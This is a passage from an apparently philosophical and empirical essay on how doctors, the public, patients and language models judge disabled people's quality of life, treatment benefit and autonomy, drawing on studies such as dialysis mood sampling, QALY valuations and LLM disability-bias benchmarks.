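A doctor can know exactly where a patient's spinal cord is damaged and still misunderstand the patient's disability. *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) describes doctors who believed that nobody with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury. These doctors refused to numb the skin for procedures such as a biopsy of the lower leg, and some of their patients were in excruciating pain. Other doctors didn't offer disabled women cervical screening or discuss contraception with them, because they assumed the women weren't sexually active. Some assumed that a disabled woman with early breast cancer would rather lose the breast than have surgery to preserve it, as if she cared less about her appearance than other women do.

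These examples come from interviews with patients, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. They do show that a doctor can apply the right label and still draw the wrong inferences from it. A better textbook would correct the mistake about pain. The mistakes about sex and appearance are harder to correct because they concern what a woman wants from her life, which probably isn't in her medical notes.

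In 1990 Connie Panzarino, a 42-year-old therapist, described her life with severe disabilities. She was mostly paralysed, could swallow only puréed food, and needed someone to reposition her every twenty minutes. She also ran a private practice, owned a house and a van, had a lover, and made art with her mouth. A doctor could predict most of her limitations from her medical records, but would be unlikely to predict that she took her blender out to dinner so that she could have the lobster.

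Even an accurate description of one person's life may not apply to another patient with the same diagnosis. Cerebral palsy and blindness affect people very differently depending on how severe the condition is, when it began, and what the person cares about.

### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. This gap is the disability paradox. People who rated their lives well and people who rated them badly both explained their ratings by whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit, and whether they got on well with the people and surroundings they depended on.

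The figure also means that almost half of this group did not call their quality of life good, and it doesn't show how nondisabled people would have answered. There is a more direct comparison in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a list that the campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled to oppose assisted suicide. Among people paralysed in all four limbs by a high spinal cord injury, 86 percent rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17 percent of emergency staff expected this. A campaign group has reason to pick the most striking figures, but even half that gap would matter in an emergency room.

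The philosopher Avram Hiller reviewed the research and found that disabled people have significantly lower well-being on average, although some disability scholars have concluded that they are on average as well off as anyone else. *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025), his post on the Blog of the APA, summarises his findings. He attributes some of the difference to ableism, but not all of it. Chronic pain and bad sleep contribute a lot in multiple sclerosis, spinal cord injury and rheumatoid arthritis, for example. When people become disabled, their well-being usually drops sharply and then recovers, but on average not fully.

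Yet Hiller also found that disabled people typically have good lives, though well-being varies widely by condition and age. People with spinal cord injuries report a much lower quality of life than people with schizophrenia, which few outsiders would guess. Adults with cerebral palsy or spina bifida do about as well as nondisabled adults, but young people with these conditions don't do as well as their nondisabled peers. Studies also define well-being differently, so their results can't be combined into a single number.

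On this evidence, outsiders are usually right that disability makes life somewhat worse on average, but they greatly exaggerate how much.

### What doctors believe

The best-known evidence about doctors needs careful reading for the same reason. Between October 2019 and June 2020, Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed American doctors in seven specialties, including family medicine, neurology and orthopaedic surgery. They sent a questionnaire and 50 dollars in cash to a random sample of 1,400 doctors, and 714 completed it, a response rate of 61 percent. Of the doctors who replied, 82.4 percent said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than people without.

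This figure combines doctors who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse", so it is weaker evidence of overwhelming prejudice than it first appears. If Hiller is right, "a little worse" is a reasonable answer about the average, and the combined figure can't show how many doctors were mistaken. It also covers disability in general, and doctors might have answered differently about deafness and about serious mental illness.

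The other answers are harder to excuse. Only 40.7 percent of the doctors were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care, and only 56.5 percent strongly agreed that they welcomed such patients. *'I Am Not The Doctor For You'* (Lagu, Haywood and colleagues, 2022) analysed focus groups in which some doctors said they had tried to discharge disabled patients from their practices, partly because they felt underpaid for the extra arrangements. More knowledge of what disability is like might not have helped those patients much.

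Personal contact with disability made little difference to the doctors' answers. Among doctors who had a significant disability themselves or in their family, 84.0 percent said that quality of life was worse with a disability, compared with 81.7 percent of the others. The survey grouped the doctors' own disabilities with their relatives', so its results can't isolate the effect of first-hand experience. Only 25 of the doctors needed an accommodation to do their job, too few to analyse separately.

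These beliefs matter most when care is scarce. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some American states' plans for rationing ventilators and intensive care explicitly excluded people with disabilities. In March 2020 the federal Office for Civil Rights warned that nobody should be denied care because of stereotypes or assessments of their quality of life. Low opinions of disabled lives also affect the numerical ratings of health states that some health systems use to set priorities.

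The doctors in these studies all had living human bodies that could be hurt, fall ill and die, but that wasn't enough to tell them what it is like to live in a different one. Having such a body may even have misled some of them. A man who can walk and tries to imagine paraplegia is likely to picture the terrible experience of losing the use of his legs rather than an ordinary day ten years later.

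### Whether anyone can know in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that for some experiences this kind of ignorance is unavoidable. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she describes experiences that change people in two ways at once. They teach a person something that only the experience could teach, and they alter what the person most cares about. Her main example is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

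1. To choose rationally in the standard way, a person must estimate how good each outcome would be for them.
2. How good an experience would be depends largely on what it is like.
3. Nobody can know what a transformative experience is like before having it.
4. So nobody can choose or refuse such an experience rationally in the standard way.

Losing a sense seems to fit this description better than having a child does. Someone who has looked after a younger brother or sister knows something about being a parent, but it is hard to think of anything comparable that would prepare a sighted person for years of blindness. Closing one's eyes for an afternoon is not enough. Blindness may also change what a person wants, so the things they dread losing may matter less to them later.

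Dax Cowart's mistaken forecast about life as a blind man appears to support Paul, but he may not have known enough about how blind people live. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks most failures of this kind have ordinary causes like this. People have "crappy" imaginations, she says, and don't think of the details. Few people have considered, for example, that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. People also trust their imaginations too much, and so dismiss those who could correct them, as when a family won't believe a depressed relative. If Arpaly is right, blind people can give a person facing blindness the facts they need.

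Other critics of Paul accept that nobody can know in advance what the experience is like, but deny that this makes a rational choice impossible. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though none of them can describe it. It would be rational to look. Similarly, if most people who went blind some years ago say their lives are good, a sighted person has reason to expect a good life after going blind, even without knowing what blindness is like.

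A box that pleases everyone is an easy case. Sarah Moss points out that only someone who knows they aren't an exception can rely on statistics about other people. Cowart had lost much more than his sight, so he might not have learned much from people who were only blind. A patient in his position would want to hear from people with injuries like his, and there may be very few of them.

Paul replies that a choice based on other people's values isn't authentic, because it should reflect how the person choosing values the experience. This objection has some force when a patient is deciding about their own future. It has much less when a doctor is judging how well a disabled patient's life is going now, because the doctor should go by the patient's values. The doctor can learn from the patient that their life is good, even if the doctor never knows what it is like to live it.

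Just as sighted people don't know what it is like to be blind, someone blind from birth can't say from experience whether sight would be better. People who lost their sight later have known both. Wasserman, Asch and colleagues (2016), in *Notes to Disability*, report that a review of scores of autobiographical books on blindness found no close connection between when people became blind and how they felt about it, though one might expect those who lost their sight later to be gloomier because they know what they are missing. However, people who write autobiographies aren't a typical sample.

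### Whether to believe people who say they are happy

Testimony can fill the gap only if it is reliable. Some philosophers doubt that it is, because disabled people who say they are satisfied may have formed *adaptive preferences*, which people form because they can't have what they originally wanted. Jon Elster explained the idea with Aesop's fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour.

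Adaptation covers several processes, however. A newly disabled person may learn new skills, take up new goals, compare themselves with different people, or get used to things that were once unpleasant. Learning to cook without sight improves a person's life on anyone's view, but giving up mountaineering for chess is harder to assess. If well-being consists in feeling good or getting what one wants, then someone who now wants to play chess, and does, is better off than someone who still wants to climb but can't. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, the chess player may have lost something despite being content.

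Barnes replies that the sour-grapes argument is circular. To show that a preference is distorted in this way, a critic has to show that the person has settled for something worse, but the two sides disagree about whether disability is worse. The critic therefore needs independent evidence, and Barnes doesn't think common sense is enough. In a passage quoted by Marsh (2019) in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, she points out that most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. Reynolds, in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, is similarly suspicious of philosophers who rely on a feeling that some condition is obviously horrible.

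People also adapt to emigrating, marrying and having children, and nobody discounts what they say about their lives for that reason. It would be unfair to apply a stricter test to disabled people.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a report just because it is cheerful, but it doesn't show that every cheerful report is accurate. *Disability, rationality, and justice* points out that people routinely adapt to mistreatment and deprivation and then say they are satisfied, so always taking them at their word could leave injustices in place. Sometimes there is evidence independent of the report, such as years of pain and broken sleep. Anyone who believes disabled people when they say their lives are good should also believe those who say that a disability has made their lives worse.

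Much testimony doesn't depend on how people judge their own happiness. Panzarino mostly described what she did and how she did it, and a sceptic could have checked whether she had a practice and a van. This is the sort of information outsiders are most likely to lack, and it is easy to put into words.

### Trying out a disability

Schools and hospitals sometimes have people spend an hour in a wheelchair or a blindfold to try to give them the experience they lack. If understanding came from experience, this should help at least a little.

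Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip For A Day*, tested the idea in two experiments with undergraduates. In the first, they randomly assigned 60 students, some of them disabled, to stations that simulated dyslexia, a hearing impairment or a mobility impairment. They ran the second in a laboratory with 50 students. Before and after the simulations, they measured the students' moods, how much the students applied disability stereotypes to themselves, how they felt about interacting with disabled people, and whether they intended to help make the campus more accessible.

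The simulations distressed the students and did not improve their attitudes to disabled people. Yet the students reported more empathetic concern and, according to *Crip for a day*, more "understanding of what the disability experience is like". This is worrying because a doctor who feels they already understand disability has less reason to ask patients about it.

Simulations can also make people's judgments worse. The National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Simulations* (2017) describes an experiment in which some students wore blindfolds. Afterwards, about half of this group believed that blind people struggle to live at home without help, compared with about a third of the others. The blindfolded students also predicted that they would take longer to adjust to going blind than the other students predicted for themselves.

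The blindfolded students experienced suddenly being unable to see, with none of the skills that blind people learn, which is far more like the first hour of blindness than the tenth year. Someone who had only read an accurate description of how blind people cook, travel and work would probably have made better predictions. The results show that a small amount of experience can be worse than none, which also counts against the idea that having once spent six weeks on crutches helps a doctor understand paraplegia. They don't show that lasting experience of a disability is useless.

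### Whether a language model is better placed than a doctor

A language model has no body, so it can't misjudge a patient's disability by imagining its own legs failing. It has also learned from far more accounts by disabled people than any doctor could read. Doctors mainly meet disabled people when they are ill, whereas a model's training text may include their political arguments and advice on which wheelchair to buy.

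But models also learn from what nondisabled people write about disability. Their training text is likely to include charity appeals that present disability as a tragedy, stories about heroic athletes, and other stereotypes that disabled people complain about. Training doesn't guarantee that a model gives more weight to disabled people's own accounts. A model could therefore know what Panzarino wrote and still respond to a new wheelchair user with pity.

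Recent studies suggest that something like this happens. *AccessEval* (2025) tested 21 models with pairs of questions, one neutral and one that mentioned a disability, across six areas of life and nine types of disability. When a question mentioned a disability, the answers contained more factual errors, had a more negative tone and relied more on stereotypes. *AccessEval* also warns that models may recommend technology that doesn't help with the disability in question.

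The factual errors are the most important finding. A more negative tone can be accurate, since an honest answer about living with chronic pain may well be gloomier than one about living without it, but getting facts wrong is always a mistake. Disabled people's accounts ought to have supplied these facts. However, the study compared a model's answers to two kinds of question and did not test doctors, who might show the same pattern if they answered the same pairs of questions.

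*ABLEIST* (2025) examined hiring scenarios written by language models. Its categories of bias include infantilisation, or treating disabled adults like children, and technoableism, which roughly means seeing disability as a defect for technology to fix. The study also tested how well models could detect such bias. With instructions alone, their accuracy on the different categories was mostly between 58 and 72 percent. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised it to between about 75 and 85 percent. So at least some of the failure came from a lack of information about what to look for, which people could supply through examples without giving the model a body.

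Recognising prejudice is easier than explaining what is wrong with it in a way that disabled people accept. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025), an audit of how well models include disabled people, cites a study that compared AI systems with disabled people at both tasks. The study's title begins "cold, calculated, and condescending". *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) examines whether AI can also rewrite prejudiced wording.

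To test fairly whether a model or a nondisabled doctor understands disability better, we could ask both to predict how particular disabled people rate their own lives and what those people would want from treatment. The model would probably know more about how people manage everyday tasks with an unusual condition, which a doctor may see once in a career. The doctor would know more about the individual patient, if they had asked. Neither advantage depends much on having a body like the patient's.

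A model can also ask, at least when it is talking to the patient. A disabled woman can tell a doctor or a chatbot that she does want children, and either can change the advice. When a model sorts job applications or ranks patients from their records, the people it misjudges have no chance to correct it.

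## Treatment benefit: judging what a treatment is worth to a patient

A treatment's *effect* is the change it makes in the body, such as a tumour shrinking. Its *benefit* is how much better the patient's life goes because of that change. Chemotherapy can shrink a tumour without benefiting the patient, for example if they spend the extra weeks of life too sick to get out of bed.

The same effect can also be a loss to one patient and a gain to another. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel out through the wall of the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Most people dread this, but after a spinal cord injury, emptying the bowel in the usual way can take over an hour. The review *Colostomy and quality of life after spinal cord injury* describes a study of 26 people with such injuries. Before a colostomy, 40 percent spent more than an hour on bowel care. Afterward, none did, and 88 percent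 took fifteen minutes or less.

Judging a treatment's effect doesn't require having had the illness, since a radiologist can measure a tumour without having had one. Judging the treatment's benefit doesn't require it either, whichever view of well-being is right. If benefit depends on how the patient feels or what the patient wants, the person judging can ask them, though a patient may dread a colostomy because of false beliefs about living with one. If some things are good for people regardless of what they want, the person judging needs a theory of what those things are, and being ill doesn't provide one.

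### Putting a number on a state of health

A doctor and a patient can often discuss benefit without measuring it, but a health system that has to choose between hip replacements and a cancer drug needs a common unit. Health economists give each state of health a *utility*, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is being dead. A state that people consider worse than death has a negative utility.

In a *time trade-off*, people imagine living for a fixed time in some state and say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest in full health. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) describe a survey in which people with colostomies imagined having 120 months to live. The median respondent would give up 18 of those months to have normal bowels. This respondent valued 120 months with a colostomy the same as 102 months without one,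 so the utility of a colostomy is 102 divided by 120, or 0.85.

In a *standard gamble*, people imagine a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them at once, and state the highest risk of death they would accept. Someone who would accept at most a 15 percent risk gives the health state a utility of 0.85. The two methods can give different results, because a person who hates gambling may accept only a small risk even to escape a very bad state.

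A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by its utility. Ten years at a utility of 0.85 make 8.5 QALYs. The benefit of a treatment is the number of QALYs a patient can expect with it, minus the number they can expect without it.

Patients and the public usually do different parts of this work. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In a separate survey, members of the public say how bad each combination of answers would be. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* used 1,200 interviews and reported a utility of −0.733 for the worst state, which has the most severe problems in all five areas. Pain affected utility more than any other area did.

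The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out in a lecture that Britain, like most places, consults the public about health states, although surveys of patients give substantially different QALYs. He thought nothing guaranteed that the two groups would agree (Kahneman, 2008). Sweden also has values based on people's ratings of their own current health. *Variations in Patients’ Overall Assessment of Their Health* aims to compare these values with patients' ratings. One reason to ask the public is that patients can be hard to recruit. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, 302 members of the public valued the seizures that brain tumours cause. Only eight people in a separate "informed" sample finished the survey, so the researchers left them out.

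Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, in *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, tested whether people answer these questions carelessly because they don't actually lose any years. They studied 498 Dutch students and 1,298 other people, using a scoring method that rewards truthful answers. The rewards made no difference, but people can answer truthfully and still be ignorant of what they are judging.

### One cure with two values

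Dialysis uses a machine to filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week. In 1978 Sackett and Torrance reported that patients on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39.

Suppose a new treatment restores a dialysis patient to full health for ten years, and the patient would otherwise have spent those years on dialysis. If we treat the ratings as utilities, the public's rating makes the benefit 10 × (1 − 0.39), or 6.1 QALYs. The patients' rating makes it 10 × (1 − 0.56), or 4.4 QALYs. The treatment has the same effect in both cases, but the calculated benefit is smaller with the patients' rating because patients rate life on dialysis closer to full health.

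The opposite happens with a treatment that keeps someone alive on dialysis for ten years when they would otherwise have died. Suppose each treatment costs £150,000 and the health system pays up to £30,000 per QALY.

| Treatment | Using the public's rating (0.39) | Using the patients' rating (0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of full health instead of dialysis | 6.1 QALYs at about £24,600 each: funded | 4.4 QALYs at about £34,100 each: refused |
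| Ten years on dialysis instead of death | 3.9 QALYs at about £38,500 each: refused | 5.6 QALYs at about £26,800 each: funded |

So when patients rate their quality of life highly, the case for keeping them alive gets stronger, but the case for curing them gets weaker. Anyone who wants health systems to believe disabled people about their quality of life has to accept both results or explain why the rating should count in one calculation and not the other.

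In *Patient characteristics and valuation changes impact quality of life and satisfaction*, German patients waiting for a knee replacement rated their health higher than the general population valued the same state. Most of this difference disappeared after the operation, so the improvement was smaller when measured by the patients' own ratings than by the public's.

### People on dialysis and people imagining it

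Kidney patients might say they are happier than they are. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, checked this by measuring mood as it happened. They gave palmtop computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the computers beeped at random times, usually once in each 90-minute period of the day, and participants rated how they had been feeling just before the beep, from 2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant).

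The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be chance. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.23. The healthy people predicted that they would average −0.38 on dialysis, which means they expected to feel bad more than good. The patients reported feeling good more than bad.

Only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined and filled in a short questionnaire reported a similar mood (0.74). A weekly average may hide some bad days, because *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* found that patients have more symptoms on the days they receive dialysis.

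The patients, in turn, overestimated how good they would feel if they had never had kidney disease. They predicted an average mood of 1.16, well above what healthy people reported. They had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, and most had presumably been healthy before that. They could describe their present lives accurately, but having experienced both illness and health didn't enable them to compare the two. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients were imagining the delight of getting well, which would wear off.

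Such mistakes can affect which treatments patients choose. A patient with bowel disease who overestimates how miserable a colostomy would make them may refuse one they need, and a kidney patient who expects too much happiness from a transplant may accept too great a risk to get it.

### Why the ratings differ

The dialysis study suggests that patients adapt, much as newly disabled people do, and that healthy people don't expect this. Loewenstein and Ubel tested whether they could correct this mistake by asking people to recall good and bad events in their own lives and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they had expected. Afterwards, people rated life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg higher than before.

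Another explanation is that people who imagine an illness focus too narrowly on what it would change. They picture the needles and the diet, but not the television programmes and grandchildren that would stay the same. Riis and colleagues cite two studies that count against this *focusing illusion* as an explanation of health ratings, although it sounds plausible.

Patients may also have changed their standards. A dialysis patient might say "very pleasant" where a healthy person would say only "slightly pleasant". To test this, Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If the patients had simply become more generous with the scale, they would have rated everything higher. They did not, but they ranked their own illness as less bad, relative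 to the other items, than people without it did.

Standards do change in some cases, however. Loewenstein and Ubel found that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than young people do, and so report less decline. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set*, which followed people for 18 months after a fracture, concluded that such changes may substantially affect valuations. Earlier studies of knee replacement found that patients rated their pre-surgery health higher at the time than they did in retrospect.

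Patients might also say they are happier than they are. In one test, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their own clinic. The others thought they were answering a general survey about life satisfaction. Both groups reported the same high satisfaction, so the patients don't seem to have been exaggerating for their doctors.

Finally, the two groups may have different cases in mind. *It must be awful for them* (2006) suggests that patients may see a greater difference between mild and severe forms of an illness than other people do. Someone who hears "emphysema" and pictures a patient on oxygen could judge that case correctly but still be wrong about most people with the disease.

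### What having been ill adds

If having an illness teaches people what it is worth to avoid it, they should still know this after they recover. For *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed. On a time trade-off, former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as the public did. Smith and colleagues think the former patients may have relied on a theory of what a colostomy must have been like rather than on accurate memories.

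Another possible explanation is that the former patients expected a reversal all along. Smith (2009) argues that hoping for an improvement can stop people from adapting to their current condition. If so, the former patients may have remembered correctly that they were miserable. But *The effect of past and present illness experience on health state valuations* also found no sign that past illness affects valuations, while people in poor health at the time of the survey gave higher values, especially to severe states.

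Experience of a condition doesn't always raise people's ratings of it. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* cites evidence that people who have had mental health problems value poor mental health lower than the public does, although they were rating imagined states. Perhaps people adapt less to depression than to a colostomy, so outsiders underestimate adaptation to a colostomy but overestimate adaptation to depression.

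The dialysis study shows that being in a particular state of health makes people much more accurate about how their days go. It also seems to shift their standards, though this probably accounts for a smaller part of the gap, which varies with the condition. The gain in accuracy doesn't extend to judging what health would be like, and it may not last after they recover. A surgeon who had a colostomy ten years ago may be no better than any other surgeon at judging what a colostomy is worth to a patient today.

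### Why neither group is simply right

Patients do not necessarily know better than the public what a treatment is worth. The colostomy patients who would have given up 18 months of life were in about as good a mood as people without colostomies. Many dialysis patients say they would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys, which would be a very bad trade if mood were all that mattered.

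They may be, since dialysis patients overestimate how happy health would make them. But Loewenstein and Ubel point out that people also care about what they can do and whether their lives have meaning, even when these have little effect on their mood. Freud, in pain from his illness, refused anything stronger than aspirin because he wanted to think clearly. In another study, three quarters of people were willing to shorten a healthy life to get better care in its last month. Among all those surveyed, the median respondent would give up more than seven months to improve one aspect of that care, such as pain, which is hard to explain by adding up good and bad moments.

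Mistaken predictions about mood can't fully explain the public's low ratings either. The exercise that reminded people how feelings fade made them more optimistic about life with a disability, but in a further experiment it didn't significantly change how much time they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. They seem to have learned that they would be fairly happy with paraplegia while still very much wanting to avoid it.

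Kahneman proposed judging policies by how people feel from moment to moment. Loewenstein and Ubel reply that a government that did only this would have little reason to prevent spinal injuries. They think neither feelings nor choices are enough on their own, and recommend combining the two in a way that depends on the decision. This seems right, because patients' reports can answer only some of the questions involved. We should use dialysis patients' reports to find out how much they suffer, but how to weigh suffering against lost abilities is partly a moral question, and patients don't become experts on it by being on dialysis.

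### Clinicians and language models as judges

Clinicians can be wrong about what bothers patients, even though they see many more of them than the public does. For *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy‐related problems*, 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and medical students from 17 countries chose the seven problems they thought harmed patients' quality of life most. Almost 80 percent chose how often patients have to change the bag, which isn't one of the seven problems in a score based on patients' own answers, while only 30 percent chose stool consistency, which is one of them. Half of the participants also matched the patients poorly when they ranked the possible answers to the score's seven questions by how much harm each did.

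Language models have done moderately well at predicting what patients would choose. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a cancer patient's choices between treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost, and had it predict others. With 28 earlier choices, it was right about 70 percent of the time, about as often as the relatives and others who decide for patients too ill to choose. With five, it was right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A second study by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, found that GPT-4's accuracy in predicting choices about kidney transplants rose from 75.5 percent with one earlier choice to 80 percent with five. Both studies used synthetic patients generated from real patients' answers, so real people may be less predictable.

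A newer model has learned a good deal about what people in general want from life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of short life stories to about 2,900 Americans and to GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, with a correlation of up to 0.36 compared with 0.22. This is partly because people are inconsistent. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74 percent of the time.

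When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, the amount of income its answers traded for a longer life was within 50 percent of the human figure. The study shows much less about health, because people's responses to being told that someone had been in good health were too erratic to compare with the model's. Telling the model a respondent's age, family situation and attitudes didn't noticeably improve its answers. They seem to reflect what a typical American wants, whereas GPT-4 needed a patient's own choices to predict what that patient wanted.

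*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of knowledge. On 961 questions from general surveys, each of sixteen models predicted the results about as well as a random sample of 6 to 23 people would. Giving the strongest model the real results of three other questions improved its predictions as much as adding 7 people to the sample would. Such predictions are useful to a researcher with a small budget, but a survey of 1,200 Nigerians is still far better.

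Models are less dependable when they have to rate a patient's condition from a conversation. *Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state* tested how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored difficulties with eating, moving, breathing and money in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyses the body. When the researchers ran the same transcript twice, at least one score moved by more than two points, out of a possible four, in 40 percent of cases for ChatGPT, 80 percent for Gemini and 20 percent for Claude. The models' scores also differed from the clinician's, but by no more than they differed between runs. The clinician's score can't be treated as the truth about the patient either, as the colostomy survey shows.

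*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) found a similar problem. On a scale where 1 means a score depends only on the patient, ratings from a single model with a single prompt got 0.11. Averaging across all models and prompts raised this to 0.53, and the averaged ratings did better at ranking patients, with a score of 0.82. A plausible total score can still be misleading. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire, and found that their answers to individual questions differed.

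None of these studies had clinicians and models predict the same patients' ratings of their own health, so they can't show which predicts better. A model that matched the public perfectly would also repeat the public's mistakes, such as predicting that dialysis patients are miserable. Models are trained on what patients write as well as what healthy people imagine, and researchers could find out which they rely on by having them predict both groups' ratings. Researchers would have to collect these predictions before publishing the human answers, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did, because a model's training data may well include accounts of the dialysis study.

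## Autonomy: being self-governing and understanding self-government

Respect for autonomy means that a patient's refusal counts even if the patient would have been better off with the treatment. A doctor could judge perfectly what a treatment is worth to a patient and still misunderstand autonomy by treating every unwise refusal as an error to correct.

### What makes a choice autonomous

Each of the three conditions for an autonomous choice (intention, understanding and freedom from controlling influence) can fail by itself. A patient who nods while half asleep hasn't intentionally agreed to anything. A woman who consents to an operation thinking it is only a test doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. If she consents because her husband has threatened to leave her, she may understand the operation, but she isn't free of controlling influence. Beauchamp and Childress treat intention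 as all or nothing and the other two conditions as matters of degree. Nobody understands an operation completely, so a patient only has to understand it well enough.

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described the four abilities that most clinicians still look for when they assess decision-making capacity: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Appreciation, the least obvious of these, means recognizing that the facts apply to oneself. A woman with a gangrenous foot lacks it if she can explain that gangrene kills people but insists that her own black foot is only dirty.

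Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. A confused man may be able to say which daughter he trusts to decide for him but be unable to compare two operations. By the next morning he may be able to do both. None of the four abilities requires the patient to choose wisely.

Much of this can be put into words, so a machine might learn it. *MedConstBench* (2026), a test of how AI systems handle medical ethics, scores autonomy on whether an answer respects the patient's right to decide, stresses giving enough information for a real choice, and takes account of people's different values and objections. None of these criteria mentions capacity, so a lenient judge could give full marks to an answer that defers to a delirious patient.

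### The engineer's sense and seven others

Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without human help. By that standard, a hospital delivery cart that finds its own way to the ward is more autonomous than Connie Panzarino, the therapist who was mostly paralysed. But a surgeon would have needed Panzarino's consent to operate on her, whereas the cart's owner may take it apart at any time.

Véliz warns against confusing these two senses and, following Nomy Arpaly, describes eight senses that philosophers have used. The hospital examples in the table are only illustrations.

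| Sense of "autonomy" | Meaning | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Personal efficacy | Getting things done without help | A patient walks to the bathroom alone |
| Independence of mind | Thinking for oneself | A patient disagrees with her family about surgery |
| Right to self-determination | Being entitled to run one's own life | Staff may not operate without consent |
| Authenticity | Acting on one's true convictions | A patient refuses blood out of lasting faith, not panic |
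| Self-identification | Seeing one's desires and acts as one's own | An addicted patient disowns his craving |
| Heroism | Living up to an ideal, such as the Stoics' | A patient faces death with perfect calm |
| Self-governance | Deciding how to act by values one endorses | A patient gives up some months of life to be at home |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Changing course for a good reason | A patient accepts surgery after learning that it is safer than she thought |

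Medicine protects the right to self-determination, and tests of capacity mostly assess self-governance and responsiveness to reasons. Independence of mind matters too, since a patient controlled by someone else isn't choosing freely. Personal efficacy is the only sense of autonomy that clearly applies to the delivery cart, and Véliz points out that it also applies to tornadoes.

Véliz thinks that moral agency depends only on self-governance and responsiveness to reasons, and that algorithms have neither. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by targeting people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software can't consider whether it is right to prey on them, or quit and find a better job. Many language models would now decline such a task if someone described it honestly. Véliz could answer that they decline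 only because their makers trained them to, though people also get many of their values from whoever raised them. This dispute matters less for bioethics because a system might recognise autonomy in patients without having any itself.

### Kant's rational beings

Immanuel Kant held that an autonomous being needs no outside authority to tell it what morality demands, because it can recognise the demand and impose it on itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that the moral law must hold for all rational beings and not only for humans. This suggests a short argument that no particular body is needed:

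1. The moral law binds a being because the being is rational.
2. Being rational doesn't consist in having any particular kind of body.
3. So a being with a very different body, or none, could grasp the moral law and govern itself by it.

One can accept the second line and still think that, in fact, only living brains can reason. Kant's view also sets a high standard for machines, because reaching the right verdict isn't the same as giving oneself a law. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn distinguishes full moral agents, which can reflect on and justify their reasons, from functional ones, which process moral information and choose accordingly. Functional agents, in Misselhorn's view, follow the norms they are given but don't reflect on or challenge them.

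Kant's account of autonomy is hard to use in defense of a patient who wants to refuse treatment. He thought that people driven by their inclinations aren't acting autonomously, and that killing oneself to escape suffering is wrong. Hospitals have to respect what the particular patient cares about, which nobody can work out by pure reason, and they don't ask whether a patient who refuses surgery is acting from duty. So even if a bodiless being could grasp Kant's moral law, it would still have to learn what each patient cares about.

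### Bodies that other people can confine and cut

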